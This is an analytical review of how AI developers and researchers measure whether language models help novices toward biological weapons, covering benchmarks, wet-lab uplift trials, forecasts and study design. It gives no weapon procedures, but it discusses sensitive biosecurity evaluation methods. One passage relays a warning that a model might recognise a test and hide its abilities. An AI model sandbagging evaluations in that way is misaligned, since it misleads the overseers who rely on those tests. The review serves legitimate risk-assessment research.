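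The Kimi K3 group's mean score was 16.5 times the Beam group's, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total. Without this person, the Kimi K3 mean falls to about 1.1 and the ratio to 2.8. The two models scored almost the same on VCT's text questions, at 52 per cent for Beam and 50.5 for Kimi K3, so the benchmark gave no reason to expect a large difference in how much they would help beginners. The trial had too few participants to show whether such a difference exists.

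The trial also had no group without AI. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives beginners material help. The low scores partly support this, because a model cannot have added more points than a participant scored, and most participants scored zero in the five hours. But this reasoning doesn't rule out material help for the participant who scored 56. A developer worried about attacks cares more about the most successful users than about the median one, and ten people are too few to show how common such a result would be.

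Anthropic's 2026 trial for Mythos Preview used more skilled people and a more informative score. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that scientists have already published. Graders checked 18 points at which an error would make the whole procedure fail:

| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
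|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Six other biologists had only the internet, and their protocols were significantly worse than those written with Mythos Preview. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures per protocol notable, but even the best protocol had two failures.

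A plan can have fewer fatal errors and still be useless, because a protocol with two critical failures fails just as surely as one with six. The average number of errors could therefore fall a great deal before anyone wrote a protocol that worked. But people in a laboratory can discover a mistake and try again, which a written task does not allow. The model alone did about as well as the biologists did with it, which suggests that the biologists added little to the written result. The groups were small, and users of the older Opus 4.5 did better than users of Opus 4.6, perhaps by chance or because the Opus 4.5 users could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

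### Harmless stand-in scenarios

Attack plans are awkward to study because testers have to keep most of the details secret. A harmless problem that needs similar skills avoids this secrecy and lets developers recruit people who know the subject well. Anthropic used such a problem to test whether Mythos 5.1 could replace scarce specialists. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists, and the other three were general microbiologists.

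The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the independent graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists with the model had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

That reading is plausible, but there were only five teams, and all of them had the model. Because no team worked without it, the exercise cannot show how far behind the generalists would otherwise have been. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, which is useful testimony but cannot replace a comparison group. Interpreting the exercise this way also assumes that defending a crop and designing a weapon require expertise in much the same way.

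Anthropic ran a larger exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026 and which only approved organisations can use (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). One scenario concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes the main results. The highest-rated report came from a team of bacteriophage experts, but no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

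The graders estimated that reproducing the Mythos 5.2 reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, against 8.4 for reports made with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released only in September. The figures suggest a substantial improvement in speed, but they are guesses about work that nobody did. They also depend heavily on the task. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reports an estimate of 72.5 working days for an earlier exercise with a Mythos model, but this does not show that the earlier model was almost five times as helpful.

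Saving time on a report that scores 3 out of 10 for feasibility may also be of little use. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have crossed it. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before release.

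### Laboratory studies

Only hands-on studies, which use harmless materials, show whether people can carry out procedures with a model's help. The company Active Site has run a large randomised trial of this kind. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models, and Anthropic is supporting longer studies of how laboratory skill and tacit knowledge affect the risk.

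Laboratory studies with human participants are slow and expensive. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that a study with enough participants costs millions of dollars, while developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands and running it on each new model costs far less. By the time a study is finished, developers may have replaced the model it tested.

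### How much can these tests establish?

Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI developers had published by June 2025 and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Most public benchmarks had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Developers described their other tests so briefly that outsiders could not interpret the scores. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published no biological evaluations.

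The tests also left out the obstacles that sceptics consider most important. These include physical skill, which people learn only by doing experiments, and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought sceptics might be overstating both, since expert virologists do not single out physical skill as the main barrier and many people already have access to laboratories. They considered Anthropic largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4 because the tests made the risk plausible, even though they could not show that it was real.

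Developers have since published more about some of their trials. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview gives the maximum score in the protocol trial (96 points), which Ho and Berg had found missing from the Opus 4 card. It does not include the rubric. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) also found that reports from all the developers it examined were weak on sample test material and on the conditions testers had used to get the best performance from a model. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed grading rubric could serve as instructions. Reflection AI's experts left several important steps out of their rubric for this reason, which made it safer but a less complete measure of whether a plan would work.

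SecureBio, which makes many of the benchmarks, accepts much of the criticism but thinks critics expect too much of a cheap test. It ranks evidence in four tiers, from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, evaluations done on a computer, real-world uplift studies, and actual attacks or near-misses involving AI. SecureBio compares evaluations to the cell experiments that drug developers run before human trials. Those experiments are less convincing than a trial but cheap enough to repeat for every candidate drug.

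The comparison with cell experiments is fair about cost, but those experiments became useful to drug developers partly because many of the drugs went on to human trials, which showed how far to trust the earlier results. SecureBio acknowledges that the link between evaluation scores and potential harm is "poorly understood". The hierarchy shows which kind of evidence to trust more when two kinds disagree, but not how much a benchmark score should change an estimate of the risk.

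SecureBio makes a stronger case for using evaluations to rule risks out. If a model still lacks some necessary knowledge after testers have done everything they can to get its best performance, it probably cannot supply that knowledge to an attacker. This reasoning holds only if attackers need to get the knowledge from the model. SecureBio also warns that a model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, and that wrongly declaring a dangerous model safe is far worse than wrongly declaring a safe model dangerous.

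Ruling out risks is also becoming harder because models now pass most of the tests. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview saturates many of its most objectively scored evaluations, so the company relies more on trends and on people's impressions of the model. As models improve, developers have to depend more on expert judgement, and the ratings of just a few experts can span most of the scale.

SecureBio suggests using laboratory studies to find out which benchmark results correlate with real success. Researchers would record where participants failed and what advice the model had given, then check whether a benchmark on the same technique separates helpful models from unhelpful ones. If it does, a cheap benchmark could replace the next expensive study, much as a crash-test dummy's reading can replace a cadaver test once engineers have fitted an injury risk curve. This would require laboratory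 studies large enough to reveal the pattern, and SecureBio counts only one so far, the Active Site trial.

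## Do results on written AI tests carry over to laboratory work?

Researchers have directly tested one link in the AI chain, from doing well on paper to doing well in a laboratory. Controlled studies have covered both written tasks and laboratory work, using models from about the same period. The models helped novices a great deal with written tasks but much less in the laboratory, where they may not have helped at all.

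### Novices on written tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading AI models with novices who had only the internet. Both groups worked on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. The problems came from eight test sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest.

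The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for novices without them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a factor of about 3.4. On the virology test, novices scored 28 per cent with models and 5 per cent without, while expert virologists had scored 22 per cent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

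The models usually scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 per cent and novices using them scored 25, so copying a model's answers would have roughly doubled a novice's score. Refusals do not seem to explain the gap, since about 90 per cent of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Novices using models clearly outscored the models alone only on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and Zhang and colleagues cut that part short after a few participants found the questions posted online.

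On one test set, a long virology design problem, the models did not help participants, who scored 53 per cent with them and 58 per cent without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the published paper the problem was based on. If so, a model may add little for someone who already has the right source. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, so the result deserves little weight.

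The study covers many kinds of task but few people. Ten participants without a scientific background answered all the short questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks, usually one each. However, a separate government study found an effect of similar size. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds (2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol of non-experts using only the internet. The institute tested selected AI-written protocols in a real laboratory to check its scoring. This supports the scores but does not show that non-experts could carry out the protocols they had written.

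### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of what novices can do in the laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the test between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

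An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before learning which group they were in. Active Site blocked AI tools on the internet-only group's devices. Four people in that group later reported occasionally using AI for help with the study, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

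The participants worked on five harmless tasks that together stood in for reconstructing a virus. Three formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive through several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. They were given a goal for each task but no method, and had to pick what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked.

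Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the assessors did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups together before anyone measured them. The investigators lowered the threshold for success in virus production after the study ended but before they learned who had used a chatbot, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour one group.

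The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Active Site also gives the success rate for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
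| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The clearest difference is in cell culture, where people with models also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among all participants, the difference in success rates falls just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference is significant, with 80 per cent of those with models succeeding and 62.5 per cent of those without (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues conclude that the models improved performance on this task. They are probably right, but the significant result is one of several secondary comparisons and excludes everyone who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

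### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished the core sequence, four of them with models. If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have put at least four of the nine in that group 76 per cent of the time (P = 0.759). The trial therefore gives no evidence of a benefit on its main outcome, and only weak evidence against one. The ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without was 0.8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Two more finishers with models would have raised the ratio to 1.2.

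The investigators had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Given the 6.6 per cent rate in the internet-only group, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12 per cent, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

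The study rules out a very large effect. Four successes among 77 people would be unlikely if the true success rate were above about 13 per cent, so mid-2025 models, used as these participants used them, enabled fewer than a quarter of novices like these to do the core work in eight weeks.

The same few people tended to succeed on all three core tasks. If success on each task had been independent, the rates in the table would imply that one or two people with models and about one without would complete all three, but four with models and five without did. Part of the reason is that participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production. It also seems likely that each group contained a few unusually able people, in which case the main result depends on how the random assignment happened to divide them.

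Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. They allowed for differences in skill between participants and assumed that the effect of AI access on one task gives information about its effect on another, so tasks with many successes help to estimate the effect on tasks with few. They estimate that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95 per cent credible interval, which contains the true value with 95 per cent probability if the assumptions are right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit is about 86 per cent. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.3 (0.69 to 2.35).

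The team did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and most of the successes came from the two easiest tasks, so the central estimate is only suggestive. The upper limit is more useful because it is below the gain that Zhang and colleagues found on written tasks, where access to models multiplied accuracy by about 3.4. The comparison is rough, since the two studies used different people and different problems, but it suggests that gains on written tasks do not fully carry over to laboratory work.

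Participants with models did get further, even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the group with models completed each step, except the last step of molecular cloning. They estimated the probability that AI access helped people to progress at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

These 21 results overlap because anyone who has reached the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead shows up again at every later step. The pattern mainly suggests that models helped people get started. In molecular cloning, for example, people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues think that people who are further along may be more likely to succeed eventually, but eight weeks was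 too short to find out.

### What forecasters had expected

Before anyone knew the result, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict it. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks:

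| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do in both conditions. The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated them most, and the superforecasters came closest. The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. The differences between groups were not statistically significant.

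The virologists' forecasts look better when judged on how much a model helps. Their two medians imply that AI access would multiply success by about 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for all forecasters together. Dividing one median by another is a crude way to read a forecast, but 1.3 is close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. The virologists made a larger mistake in estimating how many beginners can do this work with only a search engine, which nobody had measured well before this trial.

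Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the chance of the target harm, a disease outbreak in 2028 that people caused, by accident or on purpose, and that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with models and 5 per cent without, they gave a median estimate of 0.7 per cent.

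In these forecasters' judgement, a fivefold gain in the laboratory would thus roughly double the risk. Engineers get the equivalent relation for a crash dummy by fitting a curve to injury data. Here the relation consists of the forecasters' opinions, and no outcome data exist.

### The Los Alamos pilot

The task in an earlier and much smaller study was too easy, the opposite of the problem in Active Site's study. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Each had up to two attempts at a harmless three-day procedure for making bacteria produce a particular protein.

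Three people with the model and one without finished on the first attempt. After the second attempt, four with the model and three without had finished. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein in samples from three people with the model and two without. Even the larger gap after the first attempt would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the model made no difference. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups.

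Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that a good test is one that very few people can pass without AI, since a model cannot add much if most of the control group succeeds anyway. But the Active Site trial shows that a task nearly everyone fails also makes a benefit hard to detect, unless the benefit is very large. Of the trial's tasks, cell culture was closest to medium difficulty and showed the clearest difference between the groups.

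The Los Alamos team learned more from watching people work with the model than from counting results. In early trials with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A written benchmark would be unlikely to reveal this error, because whoever writes the question also describes the equipment. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should give up tests of statistical significance and concentrate on describing how people and models work together. That goes too far if a developer needs to know whether a model raises the success rate, which only a comparison can show. But when a model doesn't raise the success rate, close description is often the only way to find out why.

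### Wrong advice from the models

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It examines the conversations and laboratory notebooks of participants who had used models for molecular cloning, one of Active Site's tasks. Before starting any laboratory work, participants had to plan by choosing the right components and method. Planning requires only information and reasoning, so a language model ought to be most useful at this step.

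In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with AI models requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task. On those figures, about four in five people with a sound plan failed at the bench, which looked like strong evidence that the obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill.

Many of the 56 had requested several options, including the correct ones, but then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebook records of each person's final attempt and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong components and another four had used the wrong method. The remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded are 41 per cent of those 29, compared with 21 per cent of the original 56.

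The 41 per cent should be read as an upper estimate of how often novices succeed once they have a workable plan, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. The other 31 people might have done worse even with the right plan. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how they would have done.

Wrong advice from the models was part of the problem. In the transcripts, models recommended components and methods that could not work, and Hong and colleagues had already reported that models frequently got this task wrong. The internet-only group succeeded at about the same rate as the group with models, 18 per cent against 16. So the advice does not appear to have left people much worse off than a search engine would have, but it did not give them the advantage that the models' benchmark scores had suggested.

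Difficulty with carrying out the models' answers in the laboratory does not fully explain the gap between written tests and laboratory results. In cloning, many participants went wrong on a step that they could have done entirely on a computer. Novices' questions are also seldom as complete as a benchmark's, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much less well than 2026 models do. Zhang and colleagues' novices also got less out of the models than the models could achieve alone, on tasks that involved no laboratory work.

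### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The trial and its reanalysis are relevant to an older argument about tacit knowledge, or skill learned by doing. If dangerous work depends on tacit knowledge, a model trained on everything written about that work could still be of limited use to a beginner.

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship, and that delicate procedures require a kind of muscle memory and sense memory that reading cannot provide. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) likewise puts less weight on what AI can do in a benchmark than on what a person can do at the bench, where the work involves many small decisions and troubleshooting.

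Several of Hong and colleagues' findings fit this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn what healthy cells look like more easily from a video than from a description. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Trained scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

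Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of SecureBio, object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common failures, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier. But they argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills, and that biosecurity professionals therefore rely too heavily on inexperience to keep people safe.

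They argue that basic skills are within reach because so many people have them. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year, including teenagers at school, enter a competition to engineer biological systems. These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of those people learned from teachers, in working laboratories, alongside other learners. On the rival view, a lone beginner would lack exactly this support.

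The Active Site trial offers better support. More than half of the participants who had only the internet succeeded at cell culture within eight weeks, working without teachers in a stocked laboratory with unlimited attempts. Specialists had regarded the skill as tacit and expected it to be hard for novices, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

The molecular cloning results had seemed to support the opposite conclusion, but the reanalysis removes much of that support. Of the 48 people with models who requested materials but did not complete the task, 31 had a plan that could not have worked. At least at first, they lacked correct information, which a better model can supply. The other 17 had a workable plan but still failed. Clumsy technique may explain some of those failures, but so may bad advice at a later stage or running out of time. The reanalysis therefore lowers the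 share of failures that anyone can confidently blame on tacit knowledge, but it does not measure the actual share.

It also makes the trial less reassuring about the future. Improved language models would probably be slow to overcome a lack of hand skills, but wrong answers stop being an obstacle as soon as the models answer correctly.

### Newer models

The trial tested models available in mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants, and think a new trial could find more uplift.

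A rough calculation suggests that correcting planning errors alone could have produced a difference large enough for the trial to detect. If all 60 people who requested materials had planned correctly, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. That is 32 per cent of the whole group, against 18 per cent of the people with only the internet. Since 41 per cent is probably too high, 32 per cent probably is too, and the calculation covers only one of the three tasks.

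No published trial as large as the 2025 one has tested whether a newer model would help novices in the laboratory. A newer model may correctly answer a question from a 2025 participant, but this is another written test, and a novice would still have to ask the question, believe the answer and act on it correctly. The UK AI Security Institute says that in its internal studies novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates, and more motivated participants might both consult a model more and work harder in the laboratory. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* mentions uplift research still in progress. The forecasters had seen the 2025 result and did not expect a dramatic change. Their median prediction was that 7 per cent of novices with models would complete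 the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11 per cent in 2030.

Developers are also trying to make their benchmarks more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and results from failed experiments. These tasks may well be a better surrogate than tidy questions, but only laboratory trials can establish that.

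One trial cannot show which benchmarks to trust. Participants could switch between models from three companies, so the result is an average across those models. Researchers need results for models with different benchmark scores to learn whether a higher score means more help in the laboratory, just as an engineer needs tests at several chest deflections to draw an injury risk curve. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, proposes in a post for the evaluation organisation METR that researchers run such trials about every six months and use them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each new model.

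Righetti thinks laboratory trials like Active Site's are affordable. That trial cost $1.9 million, which is more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model for participants to use would be fairly cheap. People and time are the harder constraints. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running.

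## How far is a laboratory proxy from a real attack?

Even hands-on trials with harmless materials differ greatly from a real attack. The results of Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues suggest that gains on written tasks do not fully carry over to the laboratory, and nobody can ethically test whether findings from supervised novices in a stocked laboratory would hold for someone who means to kill people. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), a review by Turner, a data scientist who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, focuses mainly on how far biosecurity evaluations are from an estimate of real-world risk.

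### What practitioners find difficult

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run human uplift studies or were running one. They discussed 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology. Seven of the 16 tried to measure how far AI could enable the worst kinds of misuse. The interviewers drew nine challenges from the conversations and sorted them by the kind of validity each one threatens:

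| Challenge | Validity at risk | One proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some routes to harm | Construct | Shared libraries of standard tasks |
| The right comparison group is unclear | Construct | Agreed conventions for control groups |
| Researchers cannot recruit the people of interest | External | Natural experiments, such as staggered product releases |
| Participants differ in their skill with AI | Internal, external | Training before the study |
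| The model changes during the study | Construct, internal | Access to fixed versions of models |
| AI help reaches the comparison group | Internal | Monitoring and restricted laptops |
| Participants know whether they have AI | Internal, external | Further statistical analysis afterwards |
| Published reports leave out details | External | Fuller reports for approved readers |
| Results date quickly | External | Standard baselines for comparing studies |

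One interviewee also suggested using AI agents as stand-in participants, to find flaws in a study before people take part.

Paskov and colleagues consider only the changing model a new problem. The other problems have precedents in medicine or social science, although the usual solutions to several of them work poorly with AI. Some of the remedies would also be much less useful for studying attacks than for studying ordinary work. A company can release a product to some customers first and compare their productivity with that of the rest, but biological attacks are far too rare for such a comparison.

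The interviews show what practitioners find difficult, but they don't measure how much each difficulty distorts a result. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, although such companies run many of the studies used to make release decisions.

### The participants

Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they must guess which of an attacker's characteristics matter and look for volunteers who share them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, and give advice on uplift studies based on interviews with people who have run them. They note that organisations sometimes recruit their own employees, or only people with security clearance. AI company staff may be better with technology than many attackers, and people with clearance may know more about the subject.

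Volunteers also have less reason to persist than an attacker, who might work for months or years, spend a great deal of money and start again after each failure. McCaslin and colleagues recommend paying participants by the hour, with bonuses for reaching milestones. That may bring their effort closer to an attacker's, but a 16-hour exercise would still be much shorter than such an attempt. Length matters because people may learn much more from a model over months than over days.

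Skill with AI also changes over time. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected a complete newcomer to AI to gain little from a model, but thought the same newcomer might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A study of beginners could therefore understate how much a model would help a practised user.

People in the field also disagree about whether to study novices or experts. One argument for studying experts is that they benefit first, since they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. A model may help trained people past their particular obstacles for some time before it can take a novice through a whole laboratory procedure. Another argument is that past attackers had training. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that attempted biological attacks in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators concluded that an army biodefence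 researcher had posted the 2001 anthrax letters.

The reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means. In a country of 300 million people with 200,000 biology PhDs, that would be about 300 people without the degree and 0.2 with it. For experts to account for as much of the added risk as novices, a model would have to raise each expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as many percentage points as it raises each novice's.

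This calculation assumes that the wish to kill is equally common in both groups, which the two historical cases give some reason to doubt. It also leaves out the many people with some training but no PhD. And it does not affect the point about early warning, because a developer who waits for novices to succeed in a trial will get that warning late, whichever group poses more of the risk.

Experts are harder to study because they differ so much. A researcher three years out of a PhD and a professor with 20 years in virology are both experts, and random assignment in a small trial could easily put the stronger ones in one group. A crossover design reduces this problem by comparing each expert's performance on one task with a model and a similar task without it, done in random order. But the two tasks have to be equally hard, and what someone learns from the model on the first task may help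 with the second.

### The task

A harmless task can cover only part of what an attack requires. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the published studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. They objected that these studies tested access to information, which is usually an early stage. An attacker would also need the equipment, materials and skill to produce a harmful agent and release it. They found no empirical study that connected better information to success at the later stages, and called for research on the whole process.

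The paper's conclusion that language models posed no immediate risk applies to the models of 2024. The part about planning rests mainly on four studies, three of which involved the same contractor. Employees of two AI developers, Cohere and Mistral, helped write the paper. Its criticism of the methods has held up better than its conclusion. Active Site has since tested hands-on work, but no ethical trial could cover every step of a real attack.

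A simple formula shows what a test of one stage leaves open. Suppose that an attack has n stages, and that p₁ to pₙ are the chances of completing each stage for someone who has completed the earlier ones. The chance of completing them all is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If a model doubles p₁ and changes nothing else, P also doubles, however difficult the other stages are. Difficult later stages are a reason to think the risk is small in absolute terms, as Peppin and colleagues argue, but they do not cancel a gain in planning.

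Even a perfect measurement of a model's effect on one stage would not establish its effect on the whole attack. Small gains at several stages can compound into a large one. A model that multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of five stages would multiply P by 5.4. But a gain at one stage can also reduce the success rate at the next, because people who pass the planning stage only with a model's help may be less able than those who would have passed anyway, and so more likely to fail later. The Active Site results are weak evidence of this, since the estimated gain was slightly smaller for the three core tasks together than for a typical single task, although both estimates are very uncertain.

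McCaslin and colleagues warn that it is hard to design a good proxy task, and also hard to tell how good it is. Researchers have to compromise. A benign agent may not perfectly simulate work with a dangerous one. Giving participants a clear protocol isolates their hands-on skill, but doesn't test whether they could have found or written the protocol. A laboratory equipped for one technique prevents participants from trying another that might have suited them better. Written tasks leave more freedom, but many of the practitioners interviewed for STREAM considered them highly dubious proxies for a real threat.

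These compromises can bias a result in either direction. Leaving out a difficult stage makes an attack look easier than it is, while restricting participants to one method can make it look harder. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule out uplift on the others. Another was unsure whether the simulated networks in a cybersecurity study were realistic enough, and said that the uplift would not matter if they weren't.

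McCaslin and colleagues suggest improving a task by piloting it first and consulting specialists throughout. Specialists can probably spot an unrealistic step, but they may be poor judges of how a novice will cope. The virologists who forecast the Active Site results greatly overestimated how many novices would finish.

### The model

Commercial AI models can change during a study without the researchers knowing. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had noticed "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" and could no longer access the earlier version. An update that reaches some participants before others makes the comparison between groups less fair. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison is still fair, but the result describes a changing system instead of one model. Fixed versions would solve this, but researchers can only get them if developers cooperate.

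An uplift study measures what people can do with a model now, but someone deciding whether to release it needs to know what people will be able to do with it in a few years. After the study ends, people may become better at using the model and build new tools around it. STREAM therefore asks developers to predict how a model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, or over the next 12 to 24 months for models that anyone can download, which a developer cannot withdraw.

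Researchers could try to keep up with new models by forecasting their effects. Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting an equation to past uplift studies,

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ,

where U is the uplift ratio, each B is a model's score on a benchmark, and each β is the weight given to that benchmark. Once they had the weights, researchers could estimate the uplift from a new model without a new trial. To find the weights, they would need to have run comparable studies on more models than there are benchmarks in the equation.

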